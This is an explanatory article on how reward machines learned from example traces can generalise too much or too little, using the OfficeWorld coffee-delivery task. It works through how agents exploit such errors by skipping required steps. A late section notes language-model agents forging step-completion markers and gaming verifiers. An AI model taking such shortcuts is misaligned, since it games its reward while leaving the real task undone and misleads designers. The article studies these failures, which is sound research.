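# Reward errors caused by task automata that generalise too much or too little from example traces

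## Task automata and how they are learned from traces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer has to specify the reward. When a task has stages, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office, the designer can do this with a task automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the notable events of an episode one step at a time and tracks progress through the task. A task automaton that also outputs a reward on each transition is called a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the format in full.

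Writing the machine by hand can be hard. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the structure of a task is often implicit and unknown to the agent, and they infer the machine from recorded episodes instead. An algorithm of this kind takes example sequences of events, with their rewards or outcomes, and returns an automaton that fits them. Many automata fit any finite set of examples but differ on other sequences, so the one the algorithm returns may reward behaviour that the designer never wanted, or fail to reward good behaviour.

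### Why "coffee, then office" needs a memory

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

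Ordinary errands do not meet the condition on rewards. OfficeWorld, a common test environment in this literature, is a 9-by-12 grid. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the agent knows which cell it is in, moves up, down, left or right, and stays put when it walks into a wall. Two cells hold coffee machines, one holds mail, one is the office, four are the locations A, B, C and D, and several hold decorations that break when the agent steps on them. The Coffee task is to take coffee to the office. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it breaks a decoration.

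An agent that moves from cell (4, 5) down into the office at (4, 4) receives a reward of 1 if it visited the coffee machine at (3, 6) a few steps earlier, and 0 if it never did. No function of cells and actions alone can return both rewards for the same move, so the reward is non-Markovian over cells. It becomes Markovian if the agent's state also includes whether it has the coffee. The automaton's current state records this, so the automaton provides the agent's memory as well as the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a task with a reward machine is an ordinary Markov decision process over pairs of environment state and machine state, which lets standard algorithms run on it.

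### Labels, traces and the machine that reads them

The automaton takes labels as input rather than grid cells. A label is the set of high-level events that are true at one time step, and a labelling function maps each transition (s, a, s′) to its label. OfficeWorld has eight events: coffee, mail, office, A, B, C, D and decoration. Any subset of these events is a label, so 2⁸ = 256 labels are possible in principle. Each special cell in this grid has only one event, so the agent can encounter only nine labels: the eight one-event labels and the empty label {}.

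A trace is the sequence of labels in one episode, together with its rewards or its outcome. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful episode in which the agent starts at (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice into the office. The episode's trace is ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩.

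In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a reward machine over a set P of events is a tuple (V, v_I, 2^P, ℝ, δ, σ). V is a finite set of states and v_I is the initial state. The inputs are the labels, 2^P, and the outputs are real numbers. The transition function δ: V × 2^P → V gives the next state for each state and label, and the output function σ: V × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward. On a label sequence ℓ₁ … ℓ_k, the machine starts in v_I, outputs σ(v_I, ℓ₁), moves to δ(v_I, ℓ₁), and does the same from each new state with the next label. This is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine with outputs on its transitions. Both functions are defined for every state and label, so in OfficeWorld each state has a successor and a reward for all 256 labels, including the 247 that never occur.

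A reward machine can distinguish histories only by properties that regular expressions can describe, so the intended automaton, the one that rewards exactly what the designer wants, exists only for tasks that can be specified with such properties. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting the visits to a state as an example of what a reward machine cannot express.

Much of the work on learning uses a more restricted variant. The automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues have an initial state u₀, one accepting state u_A for success and one rejecting state u_R for irrecoverable failure, and a run that enters u_A or u_R stays there. The states then determine the rewards. *FORM* (2025) assumes a reward of 1 on transitions into the accepting state and 0 on all others, while Parac and colleagues assign −1 to failures.

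For the Coffee task, a minimal automaton of this kind needs one more state, u₁, meaning "has the coffee". From u₀, a label with coffee but without office leads to u₁, a label with both leads straight to u_A, and a label with decoration but without coffee leads to u_R. From u₁, office leads to u_A, and decoration without office leads to u_R. On any other label, the automaton stays in its current state. The successful walk runs through the automaton as follows, with a reward of 1 on entering u_A.

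| Step | Cell | Label | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | {} | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | {} | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | {} | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ | u_A | 1 |

If the trace doesn't include the visit to the coffee machine, the automaton is still in u₀ when it reads {office} at the last step. It stays in u₀, so the reward is 0.

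### What the learner receives

Some learners classify each trace only by how its episode ended. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace in irrecoverable failure, and an incomplete trace in neither, for instance because the episode ran out of steps. An automaton is consistent with these traces when every goal trace takes it to the accepting state u_A, every dead-end trace takes it to the rejecting state u_R, and every incomplete trace leaves it in some other state. Other learners, such as that of Xu and colleagues, use the reward at every step. Their traces pair a label sequence λ with a reward sequence ρ, and a machine H is consistent with them when H(λ) = ρ for every pair.

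Reward sequences rule out more automata than a label for how the trace ended. Suppose the record contains only the walk in the table. Its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, which contradict a reward machine that gives the reward at the coffee machine. If the learner knows only that the walk ended in success, an automaton that enters u_A at the coffee machine is still consistent, because u_A has no outgoing transitions and so the trace also ends there. Parac and colleagues rule out such automata by adding the prefixes of goal and dead-end traces to the record as incomplete traces, partly to prevent overgeneralisation.

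The same system also edits the traces before learning, as several earlier ones did. It deletes empty labels and then collapses each run of identical labels into one. For example, an agent that bumps into the wall beside the coffee machine observes {coffee} twice in a row, and its trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ becomes ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩. This does no harm in the Coffee task. But Xu and colleagues also study a driving task in which a car on an ordinary road must stop at an intersection for exactly one time unit. Collapsing repeats there would give a legal stop and an illegally long one the same trace, so no automaton could tell them apart.

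Consistency also requires that the traces do not contradict each other. With noisy rewards, the same label sequence can appear twice with different rewards, and no reward machine can reproduce both. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses machines with random outputs and proves that two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy. Labels can also be noisy, for example when a sensor fails to detect the coffee. For noisy labels, Parac and colleagues attach a finite penalty to each example, so their learner can leave an improbable trace unexplained if that allows a simpler machine.

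### Three families of learner

A learner can always build an automaton consistent with the example traces by storing them as a tree, with one state for every observed prefix, but the tree leaves the reward for every new sequence undefined. To generalise, the learner needs a preference among consistent automata. The usual preference is for few states, which Xu and colleagues describe as a form of Occam's razor.

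A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a formula of propositional logic can be satisfied, can be used to find the smallest automaton consistent with the traces. The algorithm fixes a number of states n and writes a formula that can be satisfied if and only if a consistent automaton with n states exists. The solver either finds values of true and false that satisfy the formula or establishes that none exist. The algorithm tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reads the automaton off the first formula that has a solution. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent encoding in which one group of variables fixes where each state leads on each label, another marks the accepting states, and a third records which state the automaton occupies after each observed prefix. The automaton in that paper tracks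 a hidden change in how the environment behaves rather than its rewards, but the encoding comes from Xu and colleagues, who use it for reward machines.

Deciding whether a machine with at most k states is consistent with the traces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, prove that the problem stays NP-complete for Mealy machines, which include reward machines, even when the data are a single run with the output recorded at every step. With several runs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent machine whose size is polynomial in that of the smallest one, unless P = NP.

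State merging is faster than exact search but does not guarantee the smallest automaton. It starts from the tree of observed traces and merges states, undoing any merge that makes the automaton inconsistent with the traces. RPNI-RM, the version used by Xu and colleagues, runs in time polynomial in the size of the recorded traces. It sends any transition still missing at the end to a sink state with a fixed, arbitrary output. This is one completion convention, a rule for what the automaton does on a state and label pair that never appears in the data. Xu and colleagues' proof that the agent converges to an optimal policy does not hold when RPNI-RM replaces the exact search, though they report that the agent usually does converge to one in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) is an early example of state merging inside a reinforcement learning loop. The approach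 remains competitive. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report speedups of up to a thousandfold over methods that recast the inference as an integer program or as fitting a hidden Markov model.

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues turn each trace into a list of facts, such as "coffee holds at step 1", and supply the general rules for how an automaton works as background knowledge. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, then searches for the smallest set of transition rules under which every trace ends correctly. An outer loop adds states only when necessary, so the automaton has the fewest states possible under a chosen cap on the number of edges between any two states. Each edge is a formula, and even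 a short one can cover many labels. For example, "coffee and not office" covers 64 of the 256 labels, whether or not they appear in the traces. Parac and colleagues extend this approach to noisy labels.

Minimising the number of states is sensible when the automaton only has to reproduce rewards, but it can work poorly when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two rooms and can see only the room it is in. The smallest reward machine that predicts the agent's rewards does not usefully track where the cookie might be. The paper's method therefore searches for a machine that best predicts which labels can come next. This corrects a lack of memory in a machine whose rewards are all correct, but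 a machine with enough memory can still give the wrong rewards.

### Over-generalised and under-generalised automata

Let I be the set of label sequences that the intended automaton rewards, and H the set that the learned automaton rewards. An automaton with an accepting state u_A rewards the sequences that end in that state. The learned automaton is over-generalised if some sequence is in H but not in I (so H \ I is non-empty), and under-generalised if some sequence is in I but not in H (so I \ H is non-empty). Corazza and colleagues call a sequence of the first kind a false positive and one of the second kind a false negative. If the record is correct and the learned automaton is consistent with it, no observed trace lies in H \ I or I \ H, so checking the automaton against its training data cannot reveal the error.

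An automaton can generalise too much and too little at once. This can happen if the agent happened to pass the mail on its only successful trace, ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩, and the incomplete traces are that trace's two shorter prefixes and ⟨{office}⟩. A three-state automaton that requires coffee and then office fits all four traces, but so does one that requires mail and then office. No two-state automaton fits, so a search for the smallest automaton could return either. If it returns the mail automaton, the agent is rewarded for ⟨{mail}, {office}⟩, which the designer never intended, and gets nothing for ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, which is the task itself.

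Some sequences in the two sets cause no reward errors because the environment cannot produce them. Xu and colleagues call a label sequence attainable if some trajectory from the initial state yields it and every transition in that trajectory has a probability above zero. Two automata that differ only on unattainable sequences give the same rewards in every possible episode. In a typical run of the driving task, the machine inferred by Xu and colleagues' algorithm differed from the true one, but the two were equivalent on all attainable sequences. If T is the set of attainable sequences, the errors that affect rewards are those in (H \ I) ∩ T and (I \ H) ∩ T.

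However, T depends on the environment, and an automaton can be used in a different environment from the one that produced its traces. A Coffee automaton with no rejecting state rewards ⟨{coffee}, {decoration}, {office}⟩. In OfficeWorld, the episode ends when the agent breaks a decoration, so this sequence is unattainable and the missing state causes no reward error. In an environment where the agent can continue after breaking a decoration, the same automaton is over-generalised. Similarly, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) explains that demonstrations cannot teach a rule against touching something if the workspace does not contain it.

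## How an agent turns an error in the automaton into wrong behaviour

An agent with a task automaton learns over pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and automaton state. One standard algorithm for this is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way towards

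r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward that the automaton outputs for the step, s′ and u′ are the next states, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem holds for any reward machine. If the machine is a learned automaton H, the theorem guarantees the best policy for H. The intended automaton I plays no part in it.

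### When a wrong reward changes the agent's route

An over-generalised automaton doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Suppose H gives a reward of 1 on entering u_A and 0 otherwise, in an environment without randomness. A route that earns the reward on its nth and last step has a value of γⁿ⁻¹ at the start. Let m be the length of the shortest attainable route that H rewards and I does not, and let k be the length of the shortest attainable route that both reward. With γ below 1, the best policy for H takes a wrong route if m < k and a right one if m > k. In general, the agent goes wrong when some attainable, wrongly rewarded sequence has a higher discounted reward than every attainable, rightly rewarded one. In a random environment, the comparison is between expected values.

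Suppose the learned automaton for the Coffee task is missing the coffee step, so any label containing office leads straight from u₀ to u_A. The agent starts 3 steps from the office. The correct route takes 10 steps, including one to fill the cup, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Route | Steps | Value under the learned automaton | Value under the intended automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 3 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0 |
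| Coffee, then office | 10 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 | 0.387 |

The learned automaton assigns the proper route its correct value, 0.387. Its only error is that it also rewards going straight to the office, so the agent does that and earns a true reward of 0.

The exact discount factor matters little. Parac and colleagues train with 0.99, which would make the two routes worth 0.980 and 0.914, so the agent would still skip the coffee. The grid's layout matters much more. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show an OfficeWorld grid in which the agent can't reach the office without first crossing the coffee machine. A learner that sees only this grid returns the office-alone automaton, which does no harm there because the agent can't take the shortcut. In the grid of the previous section, an agent at (4, 6) can reach the office in two steps, or in four by way of the coffee machine, so the same automaton would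 make it skip the coffee.

With no discount and no penalty per step, both routes are worth exactly 1. The agent's choice then depends on its initial estimates, its exploration and how it breaks ties, so it might deliver coffee in every test even though the automaton is wrong. With a small penalty c for each step, the shortcut is worth more, at 1 − 3c compared with 1 − 10c for the proper route. Designers often use discounts and step penalties to encourage agents to finish quickly, and here either one makes the agent take the shortcut and not deliver the coffee.

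The learned automaton gives a total undiscounted reward of 1 on both routes, so a training curve based on that reward can't show whether the agent brings coffee. Someone has to check the episodes against the intended task.

### The automaton as a source of reward and as memory

The true reward of 0 can correct the agent only if the learning update uses it. Some applications have no true reward. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) builds reward machines from demonstrations, for environments whose own reward is always zero. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a reward machine without observing rewards, labels or machine states. They describe reward machines as a means of synthesising robot policies.

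If a designer freezes a machine of this kind and trains an agent on it, the machine is the agent's only source of reward. An agent trained on the office-alone automaton receives a reward of 1 every time it arrives without coffee, and further training makes it take this shortcut more reliably. Moving the automaton to a new environment adds to the risk. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2022) proposes such transfer as a benefit, because an agent that has learned to fetch a key before opening a door in one house can probably use the same rule in another. But a new house also makes new sequences attainable and changes the distances, so a wrong route that was longer than the right one in the first house can be shorter in the second.

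An agent can also use a learned automaton as memory. The environment still supplies the reward, as in the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, and the agent uses the automaton's state to track how far the task has progressed. Here the office-alone automaton causes a different failure. The agent receives 0 when it arrives without coffee, so it has no incentive to take the shortcut. But the automaton stays in u₀ whether or not the agent has the coffee. On the successful walk in the previous section, the agent has to step left from (4, 6) on the first visit and down on the second. The pair ⟨(4, 6), u₀⟩ is the same on both visits, so no fixed choice of action for that pair can produce the walk.

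Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' system combines the two uses. The environment has its own reward, but in one of their two learning methods the update takes its reward from the learned automaton. The environment signals whether the episode has ended and whether it succeeded, and the algorithm compares this signal with the automaton's state before every update. If the agent walks into the office without coffee, the automaton is in u_A while the episode is still running. The algorithm then relearns the automaton and skips the update, so the wrong reward never reaches the estimates. Parac and colleagues also train on the learned machine's reward, but they update the policy first and relearn only when the average error passes a threshold, so wrong rewards can shape the policy until then.

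An automaton can also restrict what the agent can do. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' other method, which is hierarchical, the agent learns one sub-policy for each edge of the automaton, and a controller chooses among them. The office-alone automaton has only one edge out of u₀, so from there the controller can choose only the sub-policy that heads for the office. It can't select individual moves either. Even if the controller learns from the true reward, it can't send the agent for coffee until the automaton changes.

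In several of these algorithms, the automaton also determines when the episode ends. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm ends it when the machine reaches a terminal state, and Parac and colleagues' algorithm ends it when the combined probability of the accepting and rejecting states is at least 0.5. If the automaton accepts too early, the episode therefore ends before the agent can go back for the coffee and finish the task.

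### How wrong rewards leak in through counterfactual updates

Using the automaton only as memory might seem to keep its reward errors out of the agent's estimates. With Q-learning for reward machines, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues build on, it does not. The algorithm keeps a separate table of estimates q^v for each machine state v. Suppose the machine is in state v, and the agent takes action a in s and observes the label ℓ. The algorithm then does the following:

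1. It updates q^v(s, a) with the reward that the environment actually gave.
2. For every other machine state w, it looks up the next state δ(w, ℓ) and the reward σ(w, ℓ) in the learned machine, and updates q^w(s, a) with that reward.

The updates in step 2 are counterfactual. They estimate what the same move would have earned if the machine had been in state w, and they make learning much faster. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches the office before it has any coffee. The visit earns nothing, but the agent uses it to learn the way to the office, which it will need once it has the coffee. But the environment can supply a reward only for the history that happened. All the other rewards come from σ, the output function of the learned machine, so errors in the machine can make these rewards wrong.

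Suppose the learned machine has a state v₀ for "no coffee" and a state v₁ for "has the coffee". In v₁, it correctly gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office. But it also gives 1 for reaching the mail and treats the task as finished there, because no recorded trace contains mail after coffee. Whenever the agent crosses the mail cell without coffee, the environment gives 0 and the estimate for v₀ is right, but the same step moves the estimate for v₁ towards 1. When the agent later picks up the coffee, it heads for the mail if the mail is closer than the office, although the environment has never given a reward there.

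Xu and colleagues' algorithm tends to detect this error. When the agent reaches the mail with the coffee, the environment gives 0, and the contradiction leads the algorithm to infer a new machine. The practical version collects contradictions in batches, so the old machine can stay in use for a while. If nothing ever triggers relearning, the agent keeps learning from both true and counterfactual rewards, which conflict. Suppose nine out of ten crossings of the mail cell happen without coffee. The update for v₁ then has a target of 1 nine times and 0 once, and with a small fixed learning rate the estimate hovers around 0.9. An agent one step from the mail and three steps from the office would value the mail at 0.9 and the office at 0.81, and choose the mail.

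A reward that is wrongly missing is harder to detect this way. If the learned machine gives 0 for reaching the office in v₁, every visit to the office without coffee lowers the estimate for arriving with coffee. The agent then has less reason to bring coffee to the office, which is the only trip that would reveal the error.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method can also update on wrong rewards, because it checks only the automaton's current state before each update and uses the learned automaton's rewards unchecked for all the other states. An agent can avoid this by updating only the pair ⟨s, u⟩ it is in, with the reward it observed, but it then loses the extra experience that makes the algorithm fast. Under the conditions of Xu and colleagues' convergence proof, the problem is temporary, since the learned machine eventually gives the right reward for every attainable sequence.

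### Learned automata and the definition of reward hacking

The agent that skips the coffee is an instance of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

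J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let J₁ be the value under the learned automaton and J₂ the value under the intended one. The proper route and the shortcut satisfy the definition because the proper route has a lower J₁ than the shortcut (0.387 < 0.81) but a higher J₂ (0.387 > 0).

The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, so it covers cases in which an optimal agent may behave well. In the undiscounted version of the example, the two routes tie under the learned automaton, but the two automata are still a hackable pair. One policy takes the shortcut, and the other tosses a coin at the start and either delivers the coffee properly or does nothing. The shortcut has a value of 1 under the learned automaton and 0 under the intended one, while the coin-toss policy has a value of 0.5 under both, so the automata rank the two policies in opposite orders.

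This is an example of a general result. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The result applies to learned and intended automata once the state includes the environment's state and the current state of each automaton. By this definition, almost any learned automaton with an error that matters is hackable, so hackability doesn't help much to distinguish dangerous errors from mild ones. The comparison of m and k above is more useful for that, but it needs to be redone for every environment.

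Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and later work has loosened it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving, and considers reward functions that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition suits automata learned from demonstrations. If the demonstrators always bring coffee, the office-alone automaton gives their walks the same rewards as the intended one. The agent trained on it earns 0 true reward, less than the demonstrators, so it is reward hacking. If the base policy never delivers coffee, however, the same shortcut doesn't count as reward hacking, because the agent does no worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition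 and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense.

The term "reward hacking" now also covers behaviour that need not come from a faulty training reward. A post titled *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", where training reinforces unwanted behaviour that scores well, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. The coffee agent belongs to the first category, but the behaviour can look the same in both. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents on multi-step tasks with tools, uses the category "sequence manipulation" for skipping required earlier steps, for instance by forging a marker that says a step is complete. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a case closer to the coffee agent, in which language models, after reinforcement learning, exploit assumptions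 built into a verifier about what counts as correct and avoid the reasoning the task was meant to require.

### Experimental evidence

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to measure an agent exploiting an automaton inferred from traces. For small tasks, the convergence theorem and the arithmetic above show what an optimal agent does with a given wrong automaton. They don't show how often learners return an automaton with a shortcut the agent can reach, or how reliably agents with neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, would find such a shortcut.

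The experiments on learned automata mostly compare returns. Parac and colleagues find that agents with learned machines match agents with a handcrafted one on the Coffee task. In a harder test with noisy coffee, office and decoration sensors, the learned machines did better because they were less prone to false detections like those that could move the handcrafted machine from u₀ to u_A and end the episode early. A departure from the handcrafted automaton can therefore help. But these comparisons don't show how much of an agent's reward came from sequences that the designer would reject.

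Some researchers take precautions against reward exploitation. *ARM-FM* (2025) has a foundation model write reward machines and instructs a reviewing model to check, among other things, that the size of the rewards doesn't allow reward hacking. Wu and colleagues put negative rewards on backward transitions in their randomly generated test machines so that no agent can collect reward endlessly. Neither precaution measures how often agents would exploit the rewards without it.

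There is more evidence for other kinds of reward. Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxy rewards led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. They also describe a pattern in which the true reward first rises with training, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The Coffee task could produce this pattern too. A half-trained agent wanders and sometimes crosses a coffee machine by chance on its way to the office. As its route gets shorter, these accidental deliveries stop. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several in which an agent met the literal terms of its reward but not the purpose of the task. These accounts show that exploitation happens, but they were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often it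 happens.

The closest measurement is of a learned reward model, not an automaton. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) counts false positives, which are neutral or unsafe states that the model classifies as good. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the baseline methods learned models that wrongly treated moving past the goal region as good. In the paper's method, a person judges hypothetical behaviour generated to score highly under the current model. This lowered the false positive rate, and the resulting agent went to the goal instead of to states that the model wrongly classified as good.

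## What the automaton does with events it has never seen

The mail error in the previous section occurred because none of the traces contained mail after coffee, but the learned machine still needed a next state and a reward for it. The completion convention determines the next state and reward in such cases.

### How many entries the traces leave open

The Coffee automaton's transition function has one entry for each pair of a label and a state in which the task is still running. There are two such states, u₀ and u₁, and 256 possible labels, so the function has 2 × 256 = 512 entries to define. The successful walk ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ covers four of them: {} and {coffee} in u₀, and {} and {office} in u₁. If the learner deletes empty labels first, the walk covers only two.

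Most of the other 508 entries can never come up, because only nine labels can occur in this grid. All nine can occur both before and after the agent picks up coffee, which makes 18 attainable entries. The walk defines 4 of these and leaves 14 open. In the intended automaton, 12 of the 14 leave the state unchanged, and the other two, {decoration} in u₀ and in u₁, lead to the rejecting state u_R. But each of the 14 could lead to u₀, u₁, u_A or u_R and still be consistent with the walk, so there are 4¹⁴ ways to fill them in, about 268 million.

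The number 18 depends on the grid's layout and assumes perfect sensors. If one cell held both a coffee machine and the office, there would be a tenth label and two more entries. In an example from Parac and colleagues, each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real event and a 1% chance of reporting one that didn't happen. With sensors like these for all eight events, any of the 256 labels can appear on any cell, so all 512 entries matter.

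### One harmful label and one harmless label

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has the coffee, so the automaton is in u₁. The traces contain neither {decoration} nor {mail} in that state. Breaking a decoration should end the task in failure, while passing the mail should change nothing.

| Convention | {decoration} in u₁ | {mail} in u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in u₁ | Wrong: a later delivery still earns 1 | Right |
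| Move to u_R | Right | Wrong: a later delivery earns nothing |
| Move to a sink that outputs 0 | Right | Wrong: a later delivery earns nothing |
| Move to a sink that outputs 1 | Wrong: 1 per step from then on, worth 10 | Wrong: 1 per step from then on, worth 10 |
| Leave the entry undefined | No next state and no reward | No next state and no reward |

Staying in the current state is the right response to the mail but not to the decoration, and rejecting is right only for the decoration. No rule that treats all unseen labels the same way can get both right. Handling both correctly requires information from outside the traces about which events do harm.

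The two errors also have different effects. Suppose the episode continues after the agent breaks a decoration, and the office is 3 steps away across a decoration or 5 steps away around it. If the automaton stays in u₁ when the decoration breaks, the direct route has a discounted return of 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so the agent breaks the decoration. If that cell contains the mail instead and the automaton rejects when the agent enters it, the agent goes around and still delivers the coffee, two steps later. But if the mail cell blocks the only way to the office, the automaton gives no reward for any delivery, so the agent has no incentive to make one.

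### Staying in the same state

ISA, the system of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, makes staying put part of the definition of its transition function. For a state u and a label O:

- δ(u, O) = u′ if O satisfies the formula on an edge from u to another state u′;
- δ(u, O) = u if O satisfies no formula on any edge out of u.

The learner never has to learn a self-loop, because its search space contains only edges between different states. The search for the smallest set of rules also favours staying in the same state, because every change of state requires at least one rule and staying requires none. ISA leaves out the rejecting state when the record has no dead-end traces, which shrinks the search. The automaton therefore cannot represent failure until some agent breaks a decoration.

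Prob-IRM, the system of Parac and colleagues, uses the same convention. A rule in its background knowledge keeps the automaton in its current state at any step where no outgoing transition is satisfied.

In both systems the convention applies to labels that no edge formula covers, whether or not the traces showed them. The formula "office" on the edge from u₁ to u_A covers 128 labels, so {mail, office} earns the reward even if it never appeared in a trace. ISA can even learn an edge with no formula, which the automaton takes on every label. Suppose its compressed traces are the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and the incomplete traces ⟨{coffee}⟩ and ⟨{office}⟩. Two edges without formulas, from u₀ to u₁ and from u₁ to u_A, fit all three, and no smaller set of rules does. This automaton accepts any two labels in a row, such as ⟨{mail}, {A}⟩, and leaves no uncovered labels for the self-loop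 rule to handle. A single incomplete trace such as ⟨{mail}, {office}⟩ would rule it out.

Staying in the same state after an unfamiliar event is easier to justify when the machine comes from plans. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, build a machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal. A partial-order plan lists steps and fixes their order only where it matters. One task is to build a bridge in CraftWorld, a grid environment based on Minecraft. The agent can process wood and iron in a factory to make an iron bridge, or wood and grass in a toolshed to make a rope bridge. If it has wood and iron and then picks up grass, no plan continues that way, so the machine stays in the same state. The agent still receives a reward of −1, as it does for every transition that doesn't reach the goal.

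This machine ignores an event only when no plan needs it at that point, which is a better reason than the event's absence from a handful of traces. The reason holds only if the planning model includes every event that matters. If the designer forgot to model grass, the machine would ignore a step towards the rope bridge.

### Rejecting states and sinks

Rejecting an unfamiliar event makes more sense for software than for errands, because most inputs to a program are invalid in most of its states, so such an event often signals a fault. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that learns automata from software logs by state merging. The tool's sink states come from a competition on learning automata from labelled sequences, where a "garbage state" rejected every sequence that reached it, whatever came next.

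FlexFringe can also treat a state as a sink if fewer than a chosen number of traces reach it, and by default it omits sinks from the automaton it prints. The printed automaton can therefore lack transitions that occurred in the data, but only rarely. If a designer used such an automaton for rewards, a valid but unusual way of doing the task could be treated as if it had never been seen.

Rejecting unseen events also works badly when sensors are noisy. The successful walk contains no mail, A, B, C, D or decoration events. If the sensor for each of these six events gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm on a ten-step route is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. An automaton that took raw detections as its labels and rejected everything unseen would fail almost half of all correct deliveries. One that stayed in its current state on unseen events would ignore these false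 alarms. Prob-IRM works with probabilities instead of raw detections, which can be unreliable even when sensors are accurate. In Parac and colleagues' example, the coffee sensor is 99% accurate, but when it fires there is only a 65% chance that the agent is at a coffee machine, because just 2 of the 108 cells have one.

The sink that Xu and colleagues' RPNI-RM uses for missing transitions has an output that is "fixed but arbitrary", and the choice of constant matters a great deal. With an output of 0, the sink is a rejecting state in all but name. With an output of 1, an agent that enters it collects

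1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,

if the episode is long enough. Delivering the coffee is worth 1.

Suppose the agent has the coffee and {mail} leads to this sink. If the mail is m steps away and the office k steps away, the mail is worth 10 × 0.9ᵐ⁻¹ and the office 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. The agent goes for the mail unless it is at least 22 steps farther away than the office. Without walls, this gap is impossible because opposite corners of the OfficeWorld grid are 19 steps apart.

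A much smaller constant can cause the same problem. A sink that outputs c at every step is worth c / (1 − γ), so if the mail and the office are equally far away, the agent prefers the sink when c is greater than 1 − γ. This threshold is 0.1 here and would be 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99. A negative constant makes the agent avoid the mail. At −1 per step, the sink is worth −10, so the agent would give up the delivery rather than cross the mail cell. Setting the constant to 0 removes both incentives but leaves the error of plain rejection.

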